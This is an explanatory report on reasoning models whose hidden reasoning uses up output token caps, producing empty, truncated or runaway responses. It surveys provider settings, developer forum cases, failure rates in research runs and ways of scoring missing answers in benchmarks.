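# Reasoning models that use up their token budget on hidden reasoning: failures, costs and detection

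## How hidden reasoning, output caps and effort settings work

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. This working text helps with mathematics, programming and long tasks with many steps, and the leading commercial models now routinely produce it. Providers usually charge for the working text but hide it from the customer. Most calls succeed, but in some the working text uses up all the tokens the call allows, and the customer pays without receiving an answer.

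*thinkingLevel* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, describes one such call, which a developer logged in June 2026. The developer's program prompted Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models, to find the page of an investor group's website that lists its portfolio companies and to reply with only the URL. The request was 42 tokens long, where a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models process text and providers bill for it. Web search was on, and the amount of reasoning was set to "low". The model generated 63,853 tokens of reasoning and no answer. At the list price of $9 per million output tokens, the reasoning cost about 57 cents.

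### Reasoning and answer in one stream

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the request and everything the model has written so far. A reasoning model does the same, writing its reasoning, a marker that closes the reasoning, and then the answer as one continuous run of text. The provider's software splits this text at the marker and controls which parts reach the deployer, the organisation or developer that builds a product on the model.

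Two limits apply to that run. The context window is the total amount of text a model can work with at once, including the request, any earlier conversation, the reasoning and the answer. The output cap limits the tokens the model generates in a single call. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a context window of a million tokens and an output cap of about 65,000, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*. The call for the URL used little of the context window but came within two thousand tokens of the output cap. The developer suspected that the model had hit an internal limit in the middle of its reasoning. The token counts are consistent with that, but the post doesn't include the status code that would confirm it or rule it out.

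The model reasons before it answers, so if it runs out of tokens, the answer is cut short or missing. If a deployer needs a URL, 60,000 tokens of reasoning are no use without it.

Newer systems follow this order less strictly. Some OpenAI models can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude models can reason between calls to tools such as a search engine or a code editor. One task may then take many requests. Anthropic points out that each request has its own output cap, so the cap doesn't limit the total tokens the task uses. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's main guide to the feature, most current Claude models also keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context window, where it takes up space like the rest of the conversation. A long session can therefore fill the context window even if the output cap is high.

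### Three controls that deployers confuse

The output cap is a strict limit, set by the deployer, on reasoning and answer combined. Generation stops when they reach it, even if the text is unfinished. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the cap as a hard cutoff that the company's infrastructure enforces and that has no effect on how much reasoning the model allocates to the task. A deployer who lowers the cap to save money therefore gets the same reasoning, cut off earlier. Google advises lowering the effort setting instead.

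A thinking budget covers only the reasoning tokens. In the commercial services, it is closer to a target than a limit. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as "a target rather than a strict cap", with a minimum of 1,024 tokens and, in ordinary use, a maximum below the output cap. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also take a thinking budget, of up to 32,768 tokens on the Pro model. Google's *Thinking*, a page for cloud customers, calls the budget a soft limit, and Google warns developers elsewhere that a model may overshoot or undershoot it.

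Even a soft budget let a deployer estimate how many tokens would be left for the answer. One of Anthropic's examples sets a budget of 10,000 tokens under an output cap of 16,000, which leaves roughly 6,000. Anthropic and Google are now moving away from budgets. Anthropic has deprecated them on its Claude 4.6 models, and a request that sets one on Claude 4.7 or later returns an error. Google replaced them with effort levels from Gemini 3 onwards, and on 18 September 2026 it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already been using them (Google, 2026).

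An effort setting is a word such as "low", "high" or "max" that steers how much the model reasons but doesn't guarantee a number of tokens. Anthropic calls it soft guidance. At "low" Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, at "high" it almost always reasons, and at "max" there is no constraint on depth. The setting also affects the rest of Claude's response, including the answer. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes Google's levels as relative guidelines, not token guarantees. The call that opened this section used 63,853 reasoning tokens even though it was set to "low".

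The table gives the position in the autumn of 2026. The parameter names are the ones a deployer would type into a request.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap | `max_output_tokens` | `max_tokens` | `max_output_tokens` |
| Thinking budget | None; effort only | `budget_tokens`, on older models | `thinking_budget`, on Gemini 2.5 and older |
| Effort setting | `reasoning.effort`, from "none" to "max" depending on the model | `effort`, from "low" to "max" depending on the model | `thinking_level`, from "low" to "high" on Gemini 4, with "xhigh" on Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
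| Default effort | "medium" on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | "high" | "medium" on Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, "high" on Hydrogen |
| Models with no "off" setting | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 4 models, where "low" is the lowest level |
| Reasoning text by default | None; summary on request | None on recent models; summary on request | None; summary on request |

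The Gemini 4 entries come from Google's *Berpikir*, an Indonesian-language page of the company's cloud documentation.

Services between deployers and providers can complicate these controls further by converting effort settings into thinking budgets. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models through one interface, does this for models that accept only a budget. According to its *Reasoning Tokens*, "low" becomes a budget of about 20% of the output cap, "high" about 80% and "max" about 95%. A deployer who chooses "max" with a cap of 2,000 tokens therefore leaves about 100 tokens for the answer, probably without meaning to. Raising the cap also raises the reasoning budget in proportion.

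As the table shows, several of the strongest current models do not let the deployer turn reasoning off, which would be the obvious remedy for a simple task like finding a URL. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reject a request with effort "none", and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject one that disables thinking. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 lets the deployer turn reasoning off at effort "high" or below, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes the reasoning before the answer but keeps short progress notes between tool calls. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a "minimal" level, below the "low" that the forum developer chose, but Google does not guarantee that "minimal" means no reasoning, and OpenRouter lists the model's reasoning as mandatory.

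This matters most to deployers moving an existing product to a newer model, because their output caps were often set for models that answered without reasoning first. Anthropic cautions that such a cap is often too small once the model reasons about hard requests, and that the model is more likely to exhaust it at "high" effort (the default on Claude) and above.

### What the deployer can see

Deployers can read the full reasoning of many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Those who run such a model on their own machines get its whole output stream, including the marker between reasoning and answer. Hosted services often return the reasoning too. OpenRouter does so by default when the provider makes it available, as most do, and names OpenAI's o-series as an exception.

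The three large American providers are more restrictive. OpenAI does not release its models' raw reasoning, and returns a summary only if the deployer asks for one. Google returns only the final output by default, with summaries as an option. Anthropic returns a summary by default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. On Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and on all the Claude 5 models, the default is a reasoning block with an empty text field. The deployer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic says this is to prevent misuse. Deployers can't rely on asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer, because several recent models may refuse.

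All three providers do give deployers a count of the reasoning tokens. In one sample response from Anthropic, 312 of the 348 output tokens were reasoning. The deployer pays for all 348 and, on the default settings of a recent model, can read about 36.

A deployer can learn from a token count how much reasoning took place, but very little about its content. In the failed URL search, the model could have used the 63,853 tokens to work through one search result after another or to repeat the same sentence. The developer could not tell which from the usage log.

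### Four failures

People tend to describe at least four failures, which have different causes, as the model "thinking too much". Two of them, empty output and truncated output, concern what the deployer receives. The other two, non-termination and overthinking, concern the reasoning itself, so a single call can have one of each kind.

**Empty output** is a response with billed tokens and no visible answer text. The URL call is an example. The usually suspected cause is budget exhaustion, meaning the call reached its output cap or the end of the context window before the answer was complete, but other causes are possible. *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, another post on a Google forum, describes a developer's responses that contained reasoning but no answer, although the status code indicated a normal stop. The result was the same at "low" and "high" effort and across five cloud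 projects. A larger cap would presumably not have helped, because the model had not reached it.

**Truncated output** is a response whose visible answer begins but is cut off. The same request can produce either truncated or empty output, as a piece of sample code from OpenAI shows. The code asks a model for a short script that transposes a matrix, at "medium" effort and with an output cap of 300 tokens. If the cap cuts the response off after some answer text has arrived, the program prints that text as partial output. If no text has arrived, it reports that the tokens ran out during reasoning. Which outcome occurs depends only on how long the reasoning runs. A partial script is arguably worse than none, because a downstream program may treat it as complete.

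**Non-termination** is reasoning that would not end at any practical limit, often because it repeats itself. *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs* describes this happening when Gemini 3 extracted structured data from prompts of 5,000 tokens or more. The model repeatedly checked its planned output against the required format without moving on to the answer. These responses often came close to the output limit, and about 30% of requests failed to return usable data.

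It is hard to tell from outside whether a model would ever have stopped reasoning. A call cut off at 65,000 tokens might have gone on forever or finished at 66,000, and the token count would be the same. The Gemini 3 report is more convincing than most because its author describes the content of the loop. The URL call may also have been a loop, but its log contains no evidence of one.

**Overthinking** is reasoning past the point where it helps, which wastes tokens or turns a right answer into a wrong one. A second developer in the *thinkingLevel* thread reported a likely case of wasted tokens with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. At "low" effort, the model used 62,915 reasoning tokens on a 3,863-token request and returned a 97-token answer that looked complete. At "medium", which is supposed to be more thorough, it used 1,203 reasoning tokens on a request of the same length and returned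 a 127-token answer. The developer reported only one run at each setting and did not say whether either answer was correct, so the results cannot show that the extra reasoning did harm.

Overthinking and budget exhaustion can each occur without the other. OpenAI's sample matrix script caps output at 300 tokens, but the company estimates that a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 for reasoning and the answer together. A model that ran out at 300 tokens might have been reasoning sensibly about a problem that needed 2,000. The 97-token answer is an example of overthinking without exhaustion. It arrived within the output limit, so a deployer who checked only for missing or broken answers would have counted the call as a success.

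Another of the second developer's "low" requests, with a different input, used 62,912 reasoning tokens, three fewer than the first. Two unrelated inputs are unlikely to need almost exactly the same amount of reasoning. More plausibly, something in Google's system stopped the reasoning at about that length and made the model answer. If so, the developer received a finished answer, and neither the answer nor the token count showed that the reasoning had been cut short.

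## Reports from deployed systems and benchmark runs: answers that never arrive

Evidence of missing answers comes from developers, who post failed calls on support forums, usually with the usage log, and from researchers, who report in their appendices how many of their calls came back empty. The forum posts describe each failure in more detail, but the appendices also report the total number of calls, so readers can calculate a failure rate.

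### Developers' reports

An empty response looks the same to the user whatever caused it. The posts point to three causes: an output cap too low for the reasoning, a fault in the provider's interface, and reasoning that continues until it reaches the highest limit the service allows.

In a typical low-cap case from September 2025, a developer sent o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, a prompt of 10,766 tokens with effort set to "low" and an output cap of 3,072. The log showed 3,072 reasoning tokens, an empty answer and a status code for reaching the cap. Lifan explains in *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token* that the cap was originally 2,048 and that raising it did not stop the failures. Resending the same request sometimes worked, evidently because the amount of reasoning varies between attempts. A commenter suggested a cap of about 30,000,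 which would stop only runaway generation.

*Responses API* (2026), a forum post from February, comes closer to an experiment. It tested GPT-5.2-codex, an OpenAI programming model, on a prompt about a web security flaw, with five trials at each combination of reasoning effort and token cap. At "low" effort, two of the five responses were blank under a cap of 350 tokens and none under 400. At "medium", two of five were blank under each cap. At "high", all ten were blank. A one-sentence request to run some unit tests also came back blank in all five trials at "high", even with a cap of 800 tokens. Five trials are too few to separate "low" from "medium", but ten blanks out of ten at "high" are unlikely to be due to chance.

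Another user replied that this was completely expected, and OpenAI's documentation does warn that a customer may pay for reasoning without receiving a visible answer. The author accepted that but wanted the documentation to describe what such a response contains. The response has reasoning items but no message item, so a program that reads only the answer text gets an empty string.

*Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* probably describes another failure caused by a low token cap. The developer was using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model hosted by Groq, to write short personalised texts. Occasionally a call returned nothing and raised no error. Setting reasoning effort to "low" and raising the cap helped, which fits the developer's theory that reasoning had used up the tokens. But the post gives no token counts, and a commenter pointed out that the status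 code should have shown whether the theory was right.

Faults in providers' interfaces are harder to diagnose. One developer set reasoning effort to "none" on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to turn reasoning off, and asked the model to explain the theory of relativity. Without an output cap, the model answered and the log showed no reasoning tokens. With a cap of 100 tokens, the answer was empty and the log showed 100 reasoning tokens. *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used* presents this as a bug in which the cap cancels the "none" setting, and a second user reproduced it.

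A commenter in the same thread had a different explanation. The developer was using Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two interfaces for text requests. The commenter argued that on this interface, OpenAI withholds any answer that the cap interrupts and records its tokens as reasoning. An explanation of relativity easily runs past 100 tokens, so the cap would have interrupted it even if the model had done no reasoning. Both explanations fit the developer's two runs and the workaround, which was to use the other interface, Responses. A similar request there, with the same cap and effort setting, produced ordinary text and no reasoning tokens. Rerunning the original request on Chat Completions with a cap of perhaps 2,000 tokens would help to tell the explanations apart. The whole answer would fit, so if many reasoning tokens still appeared in the log, the "none" setting would be at fault.

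The call in the o4-mini report also went through Chat Completions. If the commenter is right, some of its 3,072 "reasoning" tokens may have been part of an answer that OpenAI charged for but did not deliver.

A response cut off by the token cap can also be marked as complete. A developer asked GPT-5 "what is cell ?" with a cap of 200 tokens and received a list of meanings that broke off at "Jail: A small room". According to *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, the response had the status "completed", so a program that relied on the status would have treated the fragment as a finished answer. The field that should explain an incomplete answer was empty. A second user found that field empty every time GPT-5 hit a cap, although it was filled in correctly for GPT-5-mini.

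Comparing the token count with the cap would not have caught the error either, because the log showed 180 output tokens, 20 below the cap. The second user noticed that GPT-5's reasoning tokens appeared only in multiples of 64, which may explain the gap. If the model used 84 tokens for reasoning and the log rounded them down to 64, adding the 116 tokens of the visible answer would give a true total of exactly 200.

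*Could not finish the message* (Cavanaugh, 2026) describes intermittent failures of requests to OpenAI's GPT-5 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They began around midnight on 23 February in every US region the affected customer used, with an error message citing the token limit. The failures increased until mid-afternoon and subsided at about 6 p.m., without any change on the customer's side. Affected requests used about 12,000 tokens, retries usually succeeded after a few attempts, and raising the cap to the model's maximum of 128,000 had no apparent effect. Despite the wording of the error, this looks more like a platform fault than budget exhaustion.

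Raising the cap doesn't help in the runaway cases, because the model has already reached the maximum. NeonByteNomad posted the log of one such Gemini 2.5 Pro call in *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*. Given a 17,759-token prompt, the model used 65,535 reasoning tokens and returned no answer. Unlike the log of the failed URL search, this one includes the status code, which confirms that the call reached the output cap. A reply, apparently from Google staff, suggested setting a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens or switching to Gemini 3 Pro at "low" effort. Both settings only guide the model, so neither is guaranteed to work.

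The newest OpenAI models in these reports are GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which predate the GPT-6 series. In *Reasoning hit max reasoning limit no response returned via API/Codex*, a developer using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complains that at effort settings of "medium" and above, both models reason until they hit an internal limit and then stall. The developer had not set a cap. This is weak evidence because the post includes no logs or token counts and the thread ends without a diagnosis.

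None of these threads records a fix by a provider. According to a reply in the GPT-5.4 thread, the report went to OpenAI's engineers. The Azure errors subsided without explanation. The low caps needed no fix because they worked as OpenAI documents.

### Failure rates in research runs

In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) tested whether a model gives better answers when his software adds passages from a knowledge base to each question. He ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight reasoning model, on his own machines. He gave it each of 117 questions twice, once with the passages and once without, and capped output at 1,536 tokens. In 42 of the 234 attempts (17.9%), the model used all of its tokens on reasoning and returned nothing. O'Hare repeated both versions of every affected question with a cap of 4,096 tokens, after which only three answers were missing.

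O'Hare lost a larger share of answers in a related experiment, which compared different kinds of added passage on 57 of the same questions. With the cap at 1,536 tokens, between 35.7% and 50.0% of the answers in each group were missing. Harder questions may explain the higher rate, because all 57 were on the knowledge base's specialist subjects, while about half of the original 117 were general questions that the model answered almost perfectly. O'Hare later ran a new version of the experiment with a cap of 4,096 and one retry at 8,192 for any empty response, and the losses fell to between 1.8% and 5.4% per group, or one to three questions out of 56. He introduced the higher cap and the retry together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

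Hosted models can fail even more often. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models in twelve languages who had invented things such as the radio and the telephone. They sent each model 6,900 requests, mostly with a cap of 1,500 tokens. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave complete answers to only about 23% of requests, and MiniMax-M2.7, another Chinese model, to about 80%. When the researchers disabled reasoning for both and ran them again, complete answers rose to about 95% for GLM-5.1 and 99% for MiniMax-M2.7. They had also raised MiniMax's cap to 3,000 tokens, which may also have contributed to its improvement. Without reasoning, GLM-5.1's answers averaged 813 tokens, so the original cap would have left about 700 tokens for reasoning, which was usually too few.

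*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary, tested two Qwen3 models on 50 positions with a cap of 2,048 tokens. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B reached no final answer on 46 positions and Qwen3-32B on 31. In the reasoning the study prints as an example, Qwen3-32B tries to work out the contents of one row of the board from the standard text notation. It counts seven squares where there should be eight, keeps rechecking, and reaches the cap before it discusses the move.

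O'Hare recovered nearly all his missing answers with a few thousand more tokens, but this works only if the reasoning would have ended. In the *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) at the software company JetBrains compared their own model with small open-weight ones, including two whose reasoning sometimes apparently would not end. On what the report calls a "non-trivial fraction" of prompts, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never wrote the marker that closes the reasoning. Without a cap, they kept reasoning instead of answering, and their benchmark scores were close to zero.

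Qwen's developers do not publish a reasoning limit for models such as Qwen3.5-4B, so Kojic and colleagues had to set their own. They used a feature of their serving software that forces a model to stop reasoning after a set number of tokens, and chose 32,000, which they describe as generous but arbitrary. Under that limit, Qwen3.5-4B scored 68.3% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, while JetBrains' own model scored 58.4%. The published comparison depends heavily on the limit they chose.

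In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 77 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were, with reasoning on and off. They were looking for the length beyond which each model usually gets the count wrong. With reasoning on, 16 models used up the cap of 8,192 tokens before Dai and Fan could find that length, so they ran those 16 again with a cap of 32,768.

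The larger cap helped eight of the models. Six now reached a length at which they gave wrong answers, and two reached the end of the test, though all eight still exhausted the new cap on at least one string. The other eight ran out of tokens first again, seven of them on strings of 39 to 89 items, which would take fewer than 400 tokens to copy out. In the stored reasoning from the original runs, Dai and Fan found many cases in which the model had counted the same string repeatedly, sometimes reaching the right total and then abandoning it. The affected models include GPT-5.6-luna and several versions of DeepSeek V4, so the problem is not confined to small or old models.

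Dai and Fan also checked whether turning reasoning off had worked, and found that the provider applied reasoning anyway for eight of the 90 models they examined. They list GLM-5.1 among the eight, but the large improvement that Guey and colleagues saw suggests that the setting had some effect in their runs.

### How to score a missing answer

A benchmark needs a rule for empty responses, and the choice of rule can change the result by more than the difference between two competing models. Take O'Hare's study, where 42 of 234 answers were missing. It graded answers from 0 to 5 and has no accuracy figure, so the counts of right and recovered answers here are invented. Suppose that 144 of the 192 answers that arrived were right, and that a retry with a larger cap recovers 39 of the 42 missing answers, of which 21 are right.

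| Rule for the 42 empty responses | Calculation | Hypothetical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 144 of 234 | 61.5% |
| Drop them | 144 of 192 | 75.0% |
| Retry them, and count any still empty as wrong | 165 of 234 | 70.5% |

Counting empty responses as wrong measures what a user would get at that cap. This figure matters to a deployer who can't change the cap, but it may be a poor measure of how well the model reasons. Dropping empty responses measures the quality of the answers that arrive, but overstates the model's overall accuracy if the hardest questions lead to the longest reasoning, because those questions get dropped. Retrying comes closer to measuring the model's ability, but it gives the model extra tokens only on the questions it first failed to answer, so the final score doesn't correspond to any single cap.

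O'Hare combined two of these rules. He retried the missing answers, then dropped from both versions the three questions that still lacked one, to keep the comparison fair. Of the remaining 114 pairs of answers, 89 came from runs with a 1,536-token budget and 25 from runs with a 4,096-token budget, and he describes the result as a mixture of budgets. In another part of the study, GLM-4.6 hit a 2,048-token cap 174 times. O'Hare retried five of those responses, scored the rest as they stood, and marked the model's results as less reliable.

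Counting empty responses as wrong can make reasoning look harmful. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) switched reasoning on for the Qwen3 models while keeping the original token limit. Scores mostly rose on the three datasets covering programming, general knowledge and medicine, but often fell on the other three. The largest drop was on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. The paper attributes most of the decline to models reaching that limit before they answered. Its main results therefore use Qwen3 without reasoning, as do those of *Hallucinations on the Board*, where evaluators had nothing to grade when a commentary was missing.

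Dai and Fan treat exhaustion as a failure of the model because the budget is part of the test. When they compare reasoning with no reasoning, however, they count the 16 affected results as lower bounds and check whether a larger cap changes the comparison. The median gain from reasoning was zero with the original cap and one item after they substituted the results from the larger cap, so their conclusion hardly depends on counting exhaustion as failure.

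Dai and Fan handled missing answers differently when a content filter had blocked the request. In one set of tasks, this happened to 103 of the 244 requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They excluded the model from that analysis because they could not tell whether it would have failed the tasks or the provider had suppressed a correct answer.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 the scoring of long answers became a subject of public argument. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder, and compared them with counterparts that answer directly, for example DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

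As the puzzles got harder, the models reasoned more up to a point and then less, "despite having an adequate token budget" (Apple's summary page, *Illusion of Thinking*). Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit in how the models reason.

Much of the argument concerned one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 8,191 for thirteen. The models had to write out every move. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* reports the objection of a machine-learning researcher who posts on X as Lisan al Gaib. He argued that every model must score zero above thirteen disks because it can't produce that much output, and that Apple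 had confused running out of tokens with failing to reason.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, develops the objection. It argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, and that an evaluation should separate knowing the method from writing out every step. It also identifies a mistake in Apple's scoring. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Some of the larger versions have no solution, but Apple counted the models' failure to solve them as an error.

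Shojaee and colleagues defended the paper in a set of answers to critics, which discusses two results that weaken the objection about output limits. Models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. When the prompt included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at about the same number of disks as without it.

If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a thirteen-disk solution requires more than 80,000 tokens, which exceeds the output cap of many models. Output limits can therefore account for the zeros on the largest puzzles. But the collapse was already almost complete at eight disks, where a solution requires only about 2,600 tokens.

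Later tests support this division. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran both puzzles. Models solved River Crossing cases with more than 100 pairs once the impossible versions were removed. They still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models on up to eight disks with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No response reached the limit, which the paper takes as evidence that tokens were not the main constraint.

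That still leaves open what causes the collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for only the first part of a ten-disk solution and varied the number of moves. It also relabelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched what would be expected if small random errors accumulated. Even rare errors can cause a steep drop. In a simplified calculation where each move has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of completing 255 moves without error is about 77%, and for 1,023 moves it is about 36%. On this account, a model can have learned the method and still fail, because one wrong move spoils the solution.

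*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) fits that account. Its system completed a twenty-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. It split the puzzle into single moves, had several model calls vote on each one, and discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. The result shows that models can carry out the individual steps reliably with enough checking, but it doesn't show that one model could do so in a single long answer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine kinds of puzzle, also finds that performance collapses as solutions get longer. It attributes the collapse to models losing track of the state of the puzzle, which is harder to reconcile with purely random slips.

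The critics were right about the impossible puzzles and about solutions too long to write down, but output limits do not explain the failures on medium-sized puzzles. The original accuracy figures did not distinguish these cases because an answer that ran out of tokens, a solution with one wrong move and a response to an impossible puzzle all scored zero.

### How common the failure is

A forum post can show that a failure happens and what it looks like in a log. Some of the posts above include runnable code, and other users reproduced the fault in GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. But people seldom post about calls that worked, so the number of complaints is weak evidence of the failure rate. A popular model with a rare fault could attract more posts than an obscure model that fails half the time.

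In the research runs, the share of missing answers ranged from under 2% in one of O'Hare's groups to 92% for Qwen3-8B on chess. Most of this range reflects the researchers' choice of model, question and cap. Many of the caps were between 1,500 and 2,048 tokens, far below the 25,000 that OpenAI recommends to new users, and many of the models were small and cheap to run in bulk. A product that runs a leading model with a high cap may rarely lose an answer this way, while one that still uses the cap from an older model may lose many. Estimating the rate across deployments would require the stop codes and token counts from a large sample of ordinary calls. Providers have those records for all their customers, and each deployer can collect them for its own product.

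## A model of the shared token budget, tested on open-weight models

The failure rates in the last section varied with the model, the questions and the cap. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a simple formula connecting the three to decide whether a model should reason first or answer directly when its response has to fit within a fixed output cap. They tested the formula on open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics card, mostly ones whose reasoning they could switch on and off.

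### Accuracy under a cap

Suppose that each question has a length *L*, the number of tokens the model would write, reasoning and answer together, if nothing stopped it. Under a cap of *b* tokens, a response finishes if *L* is no greater than *b*. Let *F*(*b*) be the share of responses that finish, *p* the accuracy of those responses, and *q* the accuracy of the ones that the cap cuts off. Overall accuracy is the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

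accuracy = *F*(*b*) × *p* + (1 − *F*(*b*)) × *q*

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, with a cap of 512 tokens. With reasoning on, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the 62.6% that didn't finish, 31.8% were right. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. With reasoning off and the same cap, the model scored 93.1%, and its responses averaged 152 tokens, compared with 460 with reasoning on. There is room for a few lines of arithmetic in 152 tokens, so "off" here means short visible working.

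A cut-off response could still be marked correct because, when a response contained no marked answer, the grading software took the last number in the text, and unfinished working often contains the right number. A deployer whose provider hides the reasoning can't recover answers this way, so *q* is zero and accuracy in this example falls to about 37%. Nie and colleagues put accuracy without such recovery at under 6%, but that figure seems to count only responses with an explicit "final answer" marker, which most of the finished responses also lacked.

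Because finished responses were correct so much more often than cut-off ones, Nie and colleagues propose using a natural stop as a sign that an answer is correct, which needs no extra computation. But the 99.0% accuracy is for responses that finished within 512 tokens, which are to questions the model finds easy, and a longer cap would not bring the rest up to the same accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 17.8% of responses finished within 2,048 tokens, and only 78.7% of those were right.

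The sign also varies between models. Nie and colleagues ran a small DeepSeek model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on GSM8K with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Only 1.4% of its responses hit the cap, but its accuracy was 63.8%, so at most about 65% of its finished responses were correct.

### The cap at which reasoning begins to pay

Let *d* be the model's accuracy with reasoning off. Reasoning pays when

*F* × *p* + (1 − *F*) × *q* > *d*

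Collecting the terms in *F* gives *F* × (*p* − *q*) > *d* − *q*, so the share of responses that must finish is

*F* > (*d* − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)

The crossover cap is the smallest cap at which that share of responses finishes. For GSM8K at 512 tokens, the share is (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. If cut-off responses score zero, it rises to 93.1 / 99.0, or 94%.

This was close to what happened. At 2,048 tokens, 92.8% of responses finished and reasoning matched direct answers at about 93%, but it used nearly five times as many tokens, an average of 744 against 153. The median response needed only 540 tokens, but the crossover depends on the longest tenth of responses, so a deployer who set the cap by the typical response would have set it far too low.

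The 91% is still an approximation, because it uses the 512-token values of *p* and *q*, and both change with the cap. A higher cap lets harder questions finish, which tends to lower *p*. Responses that are still cut off get further first, which tends to raise *q*. On MATH-500, *p* fell from 100% at 1,024 tokens (when only one response finished) to 78.7% at 2,048, and *q* rose from 17.8% to 36.5%. Using the 1,024-token values to predict accuracy at 2,048 would have given about 32%, but the model scored 44.0%.

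Errors like this are the real test of the formula. As Nie and colleagues acknowledge, the formula is the law of total probability, so it must match the results at any cap where *F*, *p* and *q* have been measured. The agreement at 56.9% is therefore not evidence for the formula. The formula is useful only if values from one cap, or from a small sample, predict results elsewhere.

The model predicts accuracy with mixed success. On five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language puzzles, the values of *p* and *q* at 512 tokens predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points at 2,048 tokens but were off by 4.3 points at 1,024. On GSM8K, random samples of 50 questions predicted the full results with a typical error of 3.5 points. The 12-point error was on MATH-500, the benchmark with the longest responses, where a deployer would most need a forecast.

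### Tasks, model generations and size

The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy with reasoning off and then on. Nie and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. A smaller run with random sampling also showed a large gap in accuracy between the two settings.

| Output cap | GSM8K, off / on | BIG-Bench Hard, off / on | MATH-500, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
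| 256 | 87.5% / 18.0% | 49.9% / 16.6% | 16.6% / 4.2% |
| 512 | 93.1% / 56.9% | 66.4% / 45.8% | 40.6% / 6.2% |
| 1,024 | – | 75.1% / 73.6% | 59.8% / 18.0% |
| 2,048 | level at about 93% | 75.1% / 86.0% | 68.4% / 54.8% |
| 4,096 | – | – | 68.6% / 71.0% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that the crossover is higher for harder tasks because they take more reasoning. MATH-500 fits this account. At 2,048 tokens, reasoning still scored below direct answering, solving 81.4% of the easiest problems and 21.6% of the hardest. BIG-Bench Hard fits less well, because the model scored lower on it than on GSM8K when answering directly, yet reasoning was already well ahead at 2,048 tokens.

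This follows from the formula, because direct answers reached only 75.1% on BIG-Bench Hard. By the same calculation, about 71% of responses had to finish for reasoning to match that accuracy, compared with 91% on GSM8K. The crossover therefore depends on both the quality of the direct answers and the length of the reasoning. It also differed between the five tasks. Reasoning was 16 points ahead at 1,024 tokens on questions about dates, but still 4 points behind at 2,048 on judgements about causes.

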